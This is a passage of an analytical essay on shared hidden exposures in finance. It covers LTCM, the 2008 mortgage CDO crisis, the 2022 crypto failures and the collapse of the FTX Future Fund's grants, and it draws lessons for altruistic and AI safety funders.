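Both processes usually push prices the same way, so MacKenzie looked for cases in which they should differ. One kind was a group of similar markets in which LTCM had positions in only some. It had sold long-term options on American, British, French, Swiss and German share indexes, but not on the main Japanese one. Between June–July and September, the volatility implied by the prices of such options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points in the first five markets and by 4.7 points in Japan. MacKenzie knows of no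 clear reason why a general panic would have affected Japan less.

In the other kind of position, LTCM had bought the safer asset. It had bet that swap spreads would narrow in the United States and Britain but widen in France. Sales by firms with similar positions would therefore push the French spread down, while the flight to safety pushed it up.

| Market | LTCM's bet on the swap spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise in basis points |
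|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Britain | Narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| Japan | Neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | Wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |

Spreads rose most where LTCM had bet they would fall. MacKenzie could test nine of the fund's 13 major positions this way, and found that all nine moved as his explanation implied. The price moves in five were inconsistent with a flight to safety alone, and those in the other four were possibly inconsistent with it.

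This is good evidence that it mattered who owned an asset, but weaker evidence that imitation was the reason. Traders who had never copied LTCM could have sold the kinds of assets it held because they expected it to collapse, and MacKenzie notes that this would leave the same pattern in prices. The price data come from JWM Partners, LTCM's successor fund. Its managers had reason to prefer an explanation that did not blame their judgement, although the prices would be hard to distort.

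He also compares 1998 with the flight to safety after the attacks of 11 September 2001. JWM Partners held positions broadly similar to LTCM's and roughly broke even that month, and no large hedge fund failed. His interviewees thought that this kind of trade might by then have had only a tenth of the capital it had in 1998. The comparison suggests that a panic does much less harm when few firms hold the same positions. But JWM also used less leverage than LTCM, so we can't tell from this case which difference mattered more. In *Hedge Funds and Financial Stability*, Alquist and Lewis (2025) reviewed several episodes of hedge fund distress and concluded that LTCM was an isolated case. That conclusion deserves some caution because Alquist works for the Managed Funds Association, which represents the hedge fund industry.

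*Risk management lessons from Long‐Term Capital Management* (Jorion, 2000) argues that LTCM relied on too short a history and used the same estimates of volatility and correlation to choose its positions and to measure their risk. That makes the measured risk too low even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose many pairs of trades all have a true correlation of 0.5, and a fund estimates each from 60 days of data. The simulations by Loretan and English in the previous section imply that about one estimate in twenty will be below 0.34. A fund that wants diversification will choose those pairs and report correlations below 0.34, although the true figure is still 0.5.

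Five years of data reduce this kind of sampling error, but they do not help if all five were calm. LTCM's increase from 0.1 to 0.3 was a partial remedy, but it did not change how the fund chose its trades. Jorion compares that approach to selling options, which brings steady profits in ordinary times and very large losses in extreme ones.

### Imitation among altruists

Altruists often have good reasons to imitate one another. Most donors cannot find out for themselves whether a charity works, so many follow GiveWell, which studies charities in poor countries and recommends a few. If twenty donors each choose a charity alone, each with a 20% chance of choosing one that achieves nothing, four gifts fail on average and there is practically no chance that all twenty do. If they all follow an evaluator's single recommendation, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, only two gifts fail on average,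 but there is a 10% chance that all twenty do.

Donors who care only about the expected number of successes should follow the evaluator, but they should not treat the result as twenty independent bets. Recommending several charities reduces the problem, but some errors can apply to the whole list. For example, the evaluator might overestimate the value of preventing a death compared with raising a family's income, which would affect every recommendation.

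Deference to a few respected people has the same effect and is harder to notice. Support from five grantmakers is good evidence for a project if each of them examined it, but much weaker evidence if four of them took their view from the fifth. Roll's mortgage traders had their own models, but once they had adjusted them to match Salomon's purchases, the models no longer provided independent evidence. A grantmaker who raises an estimate after hearing that an admired colleague's is higher may well end up closer to the truth, but their agreement is then little evidence that the colleague was right.

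In AI safety, a research agenda that produces visible results attracts students, jobs and grants, much as LTCM's profits attracted capital. The newcomers share tools and check each other's findings, so they may benefit the agenda at first, as LTCM's imitators probably helped it. They also adopt its assumptions. This can happen without imitation, since people who have taken the same courses and read the same authors tend to find the same problems promising.

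The resemblance to LTCM is weaker once something goes wrong. Salomon's sales hurt LTCM by moving prices, but research projects and grants have no market price. If one donor stops paying for malaria nets, the nets that other donors have bought still protect people. The other donors' next gifts may even do more good, because some of the most valuable nets now lack funding. So an altruist can share a sound bet with many others and lose little when they abandon it, whereas LTCM was ruined partly by trades that were sound. For altruists, the larger danger in imitation is that the shared belief is false.

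That changes if projects need several funders. If three funders each pay $1 million a year to run a laboratory, it may have to close when one leaves, even if the other two still believe in it. The remaining funders might also take a respected funder's departure as bad news about the laboratory without knowing the reason, much as investors might take a fall in a bond's price as bad news about the bond. Traders marked down hurricane bonds for reasons unconnected with hurricanes.

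Few charities borrow on LTCM's scale, but they do commit to spending money they have not yet received. A modest loss of income can force an organisation with forty salaries to pay and three months of reserves to act quickly. It has no securities to sell, so it lays off staff. Layoffs harm other organisations less directly than a forced sale of bonds harms other traders, and they might even help organisations that want to hire. But layoffs can be harder to reverse than a bond sale, because the team may have taken other jobs by the time a funder changes its mind.

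Reserves and multi-year grants give organisations time, and LTCM's three-year lock-up was meant to do the same for the fund. The lock-up stopped investors from withdrawing their money, but it could not stop trading partners from demanding collateral. Similarly, a three-year grant from one funder does not protect a project against the loss of its other funders.

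## Mortgage securities in 2008: one assumption behind many assets

LTCM lost money partly because other firms had made the same trades. In the mortgage crisis that began in 2007, investors holding quite different securities lost money together because all the securities depended on the assumption that house prices would not fall across the United States at once.

### Pooling and tranching

Banks traditionally kept the mortgages they made until the borrowers repaid them. By the 2000s they were selling many of them to separate legal entities, which raised the money by issuing securities and passed the borrowers' payments on to the buyers. Issuers cut the claims on each pool of mortgages into tranches, which absorb losses in a fixed order, so that some securities were safer than the average mortgage in the pool and others were riskier. The junior tranche takes the first losses and earns the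 highest interest. The senior tranche loses money only after losses have wiped out everything below it. Tranches in between are called mezzanine tranches.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows how pooling can create securities safer than the underlying bonds. In its example, two bonds each have a 10% chance of paying nothing and otherwise pay $1. The bonds are pooled, and two $1 tranches are issued against the pool. If defaults are independent, the junior tranche fails 19% of the time, because one default is enough to wipe it out. The senior tranche fails only if both bonds default, which happens 1% of the time. With three bonds and three tranches, the chances of failure are 27.1%, 2.8% and 0.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in securities that are safer than any of the bonds. This gain depends on weak correlation. If the bonds always default together,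 every tranche fails 10% of the time.

Issuers can also repeat the process. If an issuer pools the junior tranches of two separate two-bond pools, each tranche with a 19% chance of failing, and divides the result into two new tranches, the new senior tranche fails only 3.6% of the time, provided all the defaults are independent. Yet it consists entirely of the riskier tranches from the first round. For mortgages, the first round produced mortgage-backed securities, and the second pooled their riskier tranches into a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), the general name for tranches issued against a pool of debt. Securities made from other tranched securities grew from 2.6% of CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

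Buyers wanted these products because of their credit ratings. Some funds could buy only securities with the top rating, AAA, and banks had to hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade ones. About 60% of structured products worldwide were rated AAA, compared with under 1% of corporate bond issues.

### The Gaussian copula

To rate a tranche, an agency needs to know how likely each level of loss on the pool is, which depends on how often loans default together. Agencies usually estimated this with a family of models called the Gaussian copula. A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each loan's chance of default, into a joint probability. "Gaussian" refers to the bell curve.

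The common version gives each loan a random score from a bell curve. If the loan has a 5% chance of default, it defaults when its score is among the lowest 5% of possible scores. Each score has two parts:

score = √r·M + √(1 − r)·e

M is a single random number shared by every loan, which analysts often interpret as the state of the economy, and e is a random number specific to each loan. The correlation between any two scores is r. When M is very low, most scores are low and many loans default together. A rating agency would typically simulate this 100,000 times or more and count how often losses reached each tranche.

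*The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces the model to Oldrich Vasicek, a mathematician who developed the first version between 1987 and 1991 to measure the risk of large collections of corporate loans. David X. Li, a statistician working for a Canadian bank, later extended it to cover the timing of defaults. He borrowed copulas from actuaries, who had used them to price annuities for married couples because one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying.

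Vasicek also found a formula for a very large pool of similar loans. If each loan defaults with probability p, the chance that no more than a share x of them default is:

N[(√(1 − r)·N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √r]

Here N(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below z, and N⁻¹ is its inverse. Suppose that lenders recover half of each defaulted loan, and that the senior tranche starts to lose money when losses on the pool pass 12%, so when more than 24% of the loans default. The formula gives these chances that the senior tranche loses anything:

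| Default rate of each loan | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 7.5% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.3% | 10.4% |

Fitch, a rating agency, used historical default rates that imply about a 0.1% chance of an AAA corporate bond defaulting within five years. Only the first cell of the table meets that standard. Doubling the correlation makes a loss on the senior tranche more than ten times as likely, and raising the default rate by half makes it about seven times as likely. The model's bell curve also has no tail dependence, so it tends to understate how often extreme losses happen together.

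### How re-pooling magnifies errors

Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half its value if it did. The junior tranche of each pool absorbed the first 6% of losses, the mezzanine tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche the rest. The simulation then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided it into tranches at the same points. The table gives the ratings the tranches would earn, without plus and minus signs. BBB is the lowest investment grade.

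| Tranche | Baseline | Correlation 0.4 instead of 0.2 | Correlation 0.6 | Default rate 7.5% instead of 5% | Default rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, original pool | AAA | A | BBB | AAA | A |
| Mezzanine, original pool | BBB | BB | B | B | CCC |
| Senior, re-pooled | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Mezzanine, re-pooled | AAA | B | C | BBB | Below the scale |

When the default rate doubles, the original senior tranche's rating falls, but its expected payoff falls by only 0.01%. The re-pooled mezzanine tranche starts with the same AAA rating but loses half its expected payoff. A default rate of 7.5%, at which the bonds themselves would still be rated BB, is enough to cut this tranche from AAA to BBB. The re-pooled senior tranche keeps its AAA rating in all these cases but drops to B at a default rate of 12.5%.

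Re-pooling has this effect because a mezzanine tranche is thin. It loses nothing if its pool loses 6% and is worthless if the pool loses 12%. A small rise in defaults can therefore take a security in the new pool from whole to worthless, and a higher default rate pushes all 40 towards that point at once.

The published default probabilities fit the model above if the stated correlation of 0.2 is the weight on the shared number M. The correlation between two bonds' scores is then 0.2², or 0.04. At a true correlation of 0.2, even the original senior tranche would not have earned AAA at baseline, as the previous table shows. The general result still holds, but the baseline ratings depended on the lower correlation.

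The simulation also assumes throughout that defaults in one pool are independent of defaults in the others. If the pools did well or badly together, re-pooling would produce tranches about as risky as the old ones.

### House prices as the common factor

Mortgage pools could do badly together if house prices fell nationwide. Many of the loans were subprime, or made to borrowers with weak credit. Lenders often didn't check a borrower's income, because they expected the house to gain value and the borrower to refinance. A borrower who owes more than the house is worth can't easily refinance or repay the loan by selling. Loans across the country therefore looked sound partly because lenders expected prices to rise.

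Brunnermeier (2009), in *Deciphering the Liquidity and Credit Crunch 2007–2008*, notes that the United States had not had a nationwide fall in house prices since the Second World War. Earlier falls had been mostly regional, so the rating models assumed a low correlation between regions. A pool of mortgages from many states would have been well diversified against another regional slump. Subprime securities dated only from the 1990s, so their record covered almost continuous price rises and one fairly mild recession. As with the steady funder in the second section, house prices had not moved in a way that would have revealed the dependence.

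At least one investor learned of the assumption before the collapse by asking Fitch about its model. Coval and colleagues quote Robert Rodriguez, who ran the investment firm First Pacific Advisors, describing a conference call with Fitch on 22 March 2007. Fitch's staff said that their model relied on borrowers' credit scores and on house prices rising by a low to mid single-digit percentage a year. Rodriguez's associate asked what would happen if prices stayed flat for a long time, and they answered that the model would start to break down. They said it would break down completely if prices fell by 1% or 2% a year for a long time, and that a 2% fall might harm even the AA or AAA tranches.

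When house prices fell, the models' errors all went in the same direction. More loans defaulted than the models had assumed, lenders recovered less from each, and many defaults happened at the same time. An index of 20 BBB-rated subprime securities, which had traded as high as 98.35 cents on the dollar, had fallen to roughly 5 cents by August 2008. Of 30 AAA tranches in mortgage and similar CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 later fell to junk ratings.

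Diversification had also changed when the losses would come. A large pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, so only something that hurts most borrowers at once, such as a severe recession, can cause enough losses to reach the senior tranche. Coval and colleagues compare these tranches to catastrophe bonds for the economy. The rating measured how likely a default was, but not whether it would come when the investor's other holdings were also falling.

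### Whether one formula caused the crisis

Salmon (2009), in the widely read *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's formula for much of the crisis and wrote that its users had largely ignored warnings about its limitations. MacKenzie, the sociologist who studied LTCM, and Taylor Spears interviewed 114 people who worked in or around this market, including 29 modellers. They spoke to eight of the modellers before the crisis, when nobody yet had a reason to disown the model.

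MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*, report that five of those eight gave an opinion of the model. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth conceded that it underestimated extreme events. One said it did not deserve to be called a model at all. They complained that no single correlation could reproduce the market prices of all the tranches of one pool, although in the model the correlation is a property of the pool. Five people is a small sample, and they may have been influenced by the events of May 2005, when a downgrade of General Motors and Ford disrupted the CDO market so badly that on some days the standard models could not match its prices.

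Banks kept using the model because so much else relied on it. Traders at different firms could negotiate by quoting the correlation that a price implied. Their bonuses also depended on recording a deal's expected profit on the day they made it, even if the deal ran for five or ten years. Accountants and risk controllers were much more willing to allow this if the deal was valued with the standard model. One modeller pointed out that using a better model could lose money for years while everyone else still set prices with the old one.

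The desks where these modellers worked lost money, but a loss of around $1 billion does not destroy a global bank. Mortgage CDOs caused much larger losses. Citigroup lost $34 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS $22 billion. Most banks did little modelling of these products beyond checking that they would get the desired ratings.

At the rating agencies, one group rated the mortgage securities and another rated the CDOs made from them. The second group had little data on how mortgage securities defaulted together, so it relied largely on judgement and on methods designed for corporate debt. In 2001 Standard & Poor's introduced a model with a correlation of 0.3 between, for example, two securities backed by subprime mortgages, the same figure it used for two companies in the same industry.

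Because the models assumed only modest correlations, issuers could profit by turning weak mortgage securities into AAA ones. Two issuers told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean that the market considers a security risky. Demand for these securities helped to create the very large, highly correlated defaults that the models had treated as improbable.

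MacKenzie and Spears conclude that the Gaussian copula contributed to the crisis only in combination with how the agencies used it. Their account is more convincing than Salmon's, because trading desks used the same model without ruinous results. A more sophisticated formula would not have helped much if the agencies had still estimated default rates from years when house prices were rising. Goldman Sachs estimated them from market prices instead and began to leave the subprime market late in 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suspect that the two are connected but could not interview the people involved.

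### The loss of short-term funding

Mortgage losses came to several hundred billion dollars, while American shares lost about $8 trillion of value in the year from October 2007. Brunnermeier attributes much of this amplification to how banks and funds had financed their holdings. Banks had set up investment vehicles that bought long-term assets, including mortgage securities, and financed them with commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, that lasted about 90 days. Investment banks relied on repos, in which a firm sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day. A repo is in effect a loan with the security as collateral. The share of investment banks' assets financed by overnight repos roughly doubled between 2000 and 2007.

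In July 2007 lenders lost confidence in the ratings and became reluctant to renew the vehicles' paper. The vehicle of IKB, a small German bank, could not refinance itself. IKB could not supply the credit it had promised and needed a €3.5 billion rescue.

Brunnermeier describes two spirals that follow from such a loss of funding. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of assets, financed with $10 million of its own capital and $90 million of loans. If the assets fall to $95 million, the fund has $5 million of capital left. To keep its assets at ten times its capital, it has to sell $45 million of them. That sale can lower prices further and cause another round of selling. Lenders also tend to require borrowers to put up more capital after prices fall. If they now require the fund to finance 20% of its assets with its own capital, it can hold only $25 million and must sell $70 million instead.

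These sales spread to assets that had nothing to do with housing. Mortgage securities hardly traded by then, and selling a few at a low price would have forced the owner to value the rest at that price. So firms preferred to sell assets with more buyers. Banks also hoarded cash, because they might have to support their own vehicles and could not tell which other banks were in trouble.

Gorton and Metrick (2009), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, found that when banks' doubts about one another grew, as shown by the gap between two short-term interest rates, the extra yield that investors demanded on securitised bonds tended to rise too, even on bonds backed by loans with no direct connection to housing. Lenders also demanded more collateral for each repo. They conclude that the American banking system was effectively insolvent for the first time since the Great Depression. ICMA,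 a trade association whose members use the repo market, says the calibration of Gorton and Metrick's model has fundamental flaws. ICMA has an interest in the question, since their work encouraged proposals to regulate repos more tightly. Brunnermeier's account doesn't rest on that model, and it includes clear cases of lenders withdrawing. In March 2008 the investment bank Bear Stearns suddenly could not borrow in the repo market, and within days it agreed to sell itself for $2 a share, later raised to $10. Its shares had traded at around $150 less than a year before.

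A shared lender is easy to miss when measuring diversification. Securities made from car loans and mortgages can fall together if their owners all borrow from the same nervous lenders, even if the loans have different borrowers and separate default records.

### The effect on ordinary portfolios

Investors who had avoided complex mortgage products lost some of their diversification too. Martin Leibowitz and Anthony Bova studied a portfolio spread over American and foreign shares, bonds and real estate. Its sensitivity to American shares rose from 0.65 to 0.95 in the crisis, so a 10% fall in American shares went with a fall of about 9.5% in the portfolio instead of 6.5%. The portfolio did 9 percentage points worse than a mix of 60% American shares and 40% American bonds.

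Unlike a correlation, this sensitivity does not rise merely because American shares become more volatile. In the simple model of the second section, y moves half as much as x on both quiet and turbulent days. The rise therefore suggests that the links between these assets strengthened, although this is a single episode. An investor relying on the earlier figure would have expected to lose 26% if American shares fell by 40%, but the later figure implies a loss of 38%.

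### Naming the shared assumption

Someone counting the mortgages in a pool, the states they came from or the pools behind a CDO would have found more diversification at every step. These counts left out the direction of house prices because it was not an asset in the pool.

An altruistic movement that hopes at least one of its approaches will work holds something like a senior tranche, since it loses everything only if they all fail. Suppose it has three safeguards against a disaster, each with a 10% chance of failing. If they are independent, all three fail 0.1% of the time. Now suppose they share an assumption that has a 2% chance of being false, in which case all three fail, but are otherwise independent. Each still fails 10% of the time, but the chance that all three fail is now about 2.1%, roughly twenty times as high. Adding more safeguards with the same assumption cannot bring that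 chance below 2%.

A movement can apply the stress test from the second section to such an assumption by supposing it is false and counting the projects that would survive. Rodriguez's associate did this for house prices without estimating any correlations, but someone had first told him what the model assumed.

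## The crypto failures of 2022 and the loss of the FTX Foundation's money

In 2022 a series of cryptocurrency firms failed, and the losses directly affected the effective altruism movement. The failures began in May with a run on a digital currency. Several of the firms that failed over the next few months had lent their customers' money to the same hedge fund, and two of them turned for help to the exchange FTX or its sister company, Alameda Research. FTX itself failed in November. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had become one of the largest funders of effective altruism and AI safety.

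### The run on TerraUSD

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer intends to be worth exactly one dollar. The best-known issuers back their tokens with Treasury bills and similar assets. TerraUSD, issued by Terraform Labs, relied instead on a second token, Luna. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of newly created Luna, or the reverse. If TerraUSD slipped to 98 cents, a trader could buy one, swap it for a dollar's worth of Luna, sell the Luna and keep two cents. Each trade took some TerraUSD out of circulation, which should have pushed its price back up.

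The number of Luna created in a swap depended on Luna's price. Swapping a billion TerraUSD created 10 million Luna when Luna traded at $100, but a billion when it traded at $1. A large wave of swaps could lower Luna's price, so that the next wave created more Luna and lowered the price further. The danger was small while all Luna together was worth far more than the TerraUSD in circulation, and it grew as the two values approached each other.

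In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) reconstructed the collapse from the public record of transactions on Terra's network. They found that people held TerraUSD mainly for the interest. Anchor, a lending programme on the network, paid depositors 19.5% a year, far more than it earned from borrowers. Terraform covered the difference, partly by issuing more TerraUSD. By April 2022 the subsidy had reached $6 million a day, and Terra's users had voted to lower the interest rate starting in May.

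TerraUSD had already lost its peg once, in May 2021, and recovered. The American securities regulator later alleged that a trading firm had restored the price by buying TerraUSD without other holders' knowledge. Those holders seem to have taken the recovery as a sign that the system was stable. Unlike the mortgage models, which house prices had never tested before 2007, TerraUSD had been tested, but the alleged purchases hid its weakness.

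On 7 May 2022 two large holders withdrew 375 million TerraUSD from Anchor, and its price began to slip. Other investors could see the withdrawals on the public ledger, and many withdrew theirs too. Late on 9 May the total value of Luna fell to the total value of the TerraUSD in circulation, withdrawals accelerated, and TerraUSD dropped to 75 cents. By the end of 13 May it was below 20 cents. Users had swapped $4.65 billion of it for Luna in a week, and tokens once worth about $50 billion had lost nearly all their value.

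Liu and colleagues attribute the run to growing doubts about whether the system could last, and think it unlikely that one party engineered the run. Wealthier and more experienced investors left first and lost much less, while some small investors bought TerraUSD on 9 and 10 May, hoping for a rebound. Alameda swapped more TerraUSD for Luna than any other Anchor depositor, and it could sell the Luna on FTX.

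A foundation linked to Terraform had a reserve of about 80,300 bitcoin to defend the peg, but traders knew it was much smaller than the amount of TerraUSD that might need support. The foundation had raised its first $1 billion by selling Luna. One of the two lead investors in that sale was Three Arrows Capital, a crypto hedge fund that had borrowed from most of the large crypto lenders.

### One borrower and four lenders

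Celsius, Voyager Digital, BlockFi and Genesis took in customers' crypto and paid interest on it. Rates on stablecoins ranged from 7.4% to 9% in August 2021, when most American bank accounts paid almost nothing. Customers could withdraw on demand, but the firms put the money into loans and investments that they could not quickly turn into cash. The bank vehicles of 2007 had the same weakness, although their lenders had to wait for the commercial paper to mature before getting their money back.

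The Chicago Fed's *A Retrospective on the Crypto Runs of 2022* (2023) used bankruptcy filings to work out who had lent what, and how fast customers left. All four firms had lent to Three Arrows:

- Genesis lent about $2.4 billion.
- BlockFi lent $1 billion.
- Voyager lent $350 million and 15,250 bitcoin, which together were worth about $680 million in July 2022.
- Celsius lent $75 million.

These loans add up to more than $4 billion. Voyager's loans equaled about a fifth of what it owed its customers in mid-June, and neither Voyager nor Celsius had taken collateral. Someone who split their savings between Voyager and BlockFi still depended on one borrower for a large part of both accounts.

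Three Arrows lost heavily on Terra and other investments, and a court in the British Virgin Islands ordered its liquidation in late June. Celsius's bigger problem was its own investment of about $935 million in TerraUSD and Anchor. Customers of both Celsius and Voyager began leaving in May, before they knew how large the losses were.

Customers who suspected a loss had a reason to withdraw before the rest, and they had no deposit insurance to reassure them. Suppose a platform owes 100 customers $1 each and has lost $20 of the $100. If everybody stays, each customer can eventually get 80 cents. If 60 leave at once and receive their full dollar, the other 40 have to share $20, which is 50 cents each.

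| Firm | Run | Share of customer funds withdrawn | Start of withdrawal freeze | Bankruptcy filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 9–20 May | 20% | | |
| Celsius | 9–12 June | 10% | 12 June | 13 July |
| Voyager | 9–20 May | 14% | | |
| Voyager | 12 June–2 July | 39% | 1 July | 5 July |
| FTX | 6–11 November | 37% | 8 November | 11 November |
| Genesis | 7–15 November | 21% | 16 November | 19 January 2023 |
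| BlockFi | 9–16 November | 12% | 11 November | 28 November |

BlockFi's figure looks small only because customers had already withdrawn most of their money. The company reported outflows of $4.4 billion from January to May and another $3.3 billion from June to November.

Voyager's second run began on the day Celsius stopped withdrawals. The Chicago Fed takes this as a sign that Celsius itself spread the panic. The freeze took no money out of Voyager, but it showed Voyager's customers what could happen to a company with a similar business.

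As in the Terra run, large investors left fastest. In June, customers with more than $500,000 at Celsius withdrew up to 5% of their money in a day, compared with about 3% for the smallest accounts. Small customers were more likely to still have money on the platform when it froze withdrawals.

The firms had planned for heavy withdrawals. Celsius's internal stress test assumed that customers would withdraw 20% of their funds if crypto prices fell by 40–50%. When its cash no longer met that standard in 2022, Celsius switched to a milder scenario. Bankman-Fried said that FTX had held enough to cover 24 days of average withdrawals, but that this was only 80% of what customers took out in a single day, which would make that day's withdrawals thirty times the average. The Chicago Fed adds that it is hard to verify whether any of these reserves existed.

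### Rescues from inside the same market

When Three Arrows failed, its lenders looked for help. Genesis borrowed from its parent company, Digital Currency Group. FTX invested in BlockFi and obtained the right to buy it. Alameda gave Voyager a line of credit, but Voyager went bankrupt anyway.

A rescuer protects a firm only if the rescuer is likely to be solvent when the firm needs help. The fourteen institutions that took over LTCM had large businesses outside the fund's trades. FTX, Alameda and Digital Currency Group all made their money from crypto, so a fall in crypto prices could hurt them at the same time as the firms they were supporting. Customers may still have seen the rescues as signs of strength in at least part of the industry.

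In March, Ferroni (2022) had found in *How interconnected are cryptocurrencies and what does this mean for risk measurement?* that most of the volatility in the crypto market came from links between the currencies, which amplified any price movement. His finding was about prices, but there was similar reason for caution in relying on a rescuer from the same market. BlockFi had replaced its dependence on Three Arrows with dependence on FTX, and it had also lent to Alameda.

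### Fraud and contagion at FTX

On 2 November CoinDesk reported that a large part of Alameda's assets consisted of FTT, a token that FTX itself had created. Alameda had used FTT as collateral for loans. The token's value depended on confidence in the group that had borrowed against it, so it was poor collateral, just as Luna was poor backing for TerraUSD. If Alameda got into trouble, a lender would need to sell the FTT when hardly anyone wanted to buy it. On 6 November the head of Binance, a rival exchange, announced that it would sell its own large holding of FTT.

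FTX's customers withdrew $7.8 billion between 6 and 11 November, nearly all of it in two days. FTX still owed customers about $11.6 billion after these withdrawals, and nearly 1.9 million customers had a claim when it filed for bankruptcy.

An exchange that keeps its customers' assets should be able to repay everyone in a run, and at worst it would lose its business. FTX ran out because it did not have the assets. Prosecutors said, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of the case, that Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars from customers to cover losses at Alameda. He denied it, but a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023 and a judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

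The market contagion helps to explain when the fraud came to light and why it had grown so large. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified that lenders recalled their loans in June 2022 and that Alameda repaid them with money from FTX's customers. The failure of Three Arrows had made those lenders nervous. The fraud therefore exposed people who had only left their savings on an exchange to the pressure on Alameda. The same fall in prices could still have bankrupted Alameda without the fraud, but FTX's customers would have had much less to fear. If prices had not fallen, the fraud might have gone on for longer.

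Other crypto firms besides FTX also misled their customers. New York's attorney general accused Celsius's founder, Alex Mashinsky, of falsely saying in 2022 that the company had no exposure to Terra's collapse, and Mashinsky later pleaded guilty to fraud. Bank regulators said Voyager had misrepresented how far deposit insurance protected its customers. These false statements also hid the shared exposures that a careful customer would have wanted to know about.

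FTX's failure then hurt the firms that had survived the summer. BlockFi lost its rescuer, and customers of BlockFi and Genesis withdrew more of their money. The failure also put severe pressure on Silvergate and Signature, two banks that served the crypto industry. Silvergate closed and Signature failed in 2023.

Most of the losses spread through loans and holdings that predated the crisis, so much of this was interdependence by Forbes and Rigobon's definition. Investors could not have learned much about these links from price correlations. A list of each firm's largest borrowers would have been far more useful, but most customers saw such a list only after the bankruptcies.

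### What the Future Fund had promised

The FTX Foundation's Future Fund launched at the end of February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. Fortune (2022) reported that it planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million.

In an account of its first months, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed 262 grants and investments, worth about $132 million. Artificial intelligence accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million. The effective altruism community received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. The AI grants included $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models; $1.5 million for Cornell professor Lionel Levine and his collaborators to work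 on alignment theory; and up to $490,000 for a nine-week summer course on machine learning safety.

Most of the money went to large grants, but many of the recipients had small ones. The 41 largest grants totaled $109 million, while 119 grants of under $50,000 totaled just $2 million. Many of the small grants supported students or people changing careers. One larger grant, of $175,000, went to a recent law graduate who had an offer from a law firm. The fund approved it within 24 hours so that he could work on biosecurity policy instead. Such speed is valuable, but it encourages people to make decisions that they can't easily reverse if the funder fails.

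The fund's team resigned on 10 November. In their public letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) noted that the projects at risk included philosophical research on AI and humanity's long-term future. University-linked projects had received more than $13 million in total from the fund, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

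Grantees paid in instalments were in a difficult position, because they might already have hired people for the whole project. The problem extended beyond the Future Fund. The news organisation ProPublica had a grant from another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future, and learned that the payments due in April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. ProPublica said it would continue the work with other resources, which is easier for a large organisation than for a student on a summer grant.

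### Claims for repayment

Grantees who had already received their money also risked losing it. American bankruptcy law allows a failed company's estate to try to recover gifts the company made while insolvent, usually going back at least two years. The Future Fund had existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within that period. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described some grantees who had no funding and others who had the money but feared having to return it or felt uneasy about keeping it.

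Some of those fears proved justified:

- Effective Ventures, the charity group that then included 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed in 2023 to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.
- The estate's lawyers sought information from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, about $6.5 million that it had received from FTX.
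- The estate sued Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and provides offices and events for people working on AI safety, for almost $5 million.

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

Repayment claims make losing this kind of funder worse than an ordinary withdrawal. An organisation that loses a funder has to manage without future income. If it must also return money it has already spent, it has to find that money elsewhere, possibly from donations given for a different purpose. The possibility of a claim is harmful too, because an organisation that might have to repay a grant in a year can't safely spend it now.

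### Who offered emergency money

Offers of help came within days, though they were far smaller than what FTX had promised. The EA Forum's *FTX-collapse-related resources* lists an offer of emergency funding on 13 November from Nonlinear, a small organisation that supports AI safety projects. On 16 November Open Philanthropy invited applications from the Future Fund's grantees, including those who had received their money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or depositors.

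Open Philanthropy did not promise to replace the lost grants, and it limited the programme to biosecurity, risks from AI and building the community of people working on such problems. The nearest categories in the Future Fund's accounts made up about $84 million of the $132 million it had announced by June, so roughly a third of the money had gone to areas the programme did not cover. AI safety groups were among the better placed of the Future Fund's grantees, because another large funder already wanted to support their kind of work.

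Applicants still had to meet Open Philanthropy's standard for cost-effectiveness, which it expected to raise. It warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of the applications, although it would take the value of stability into account. It also didn't plan to insure grantees against claims for repayment. One commenter on the announcement pointed out that such insurance could encourage lawsuits, since a claimant has more reason to sue someone who can pay.

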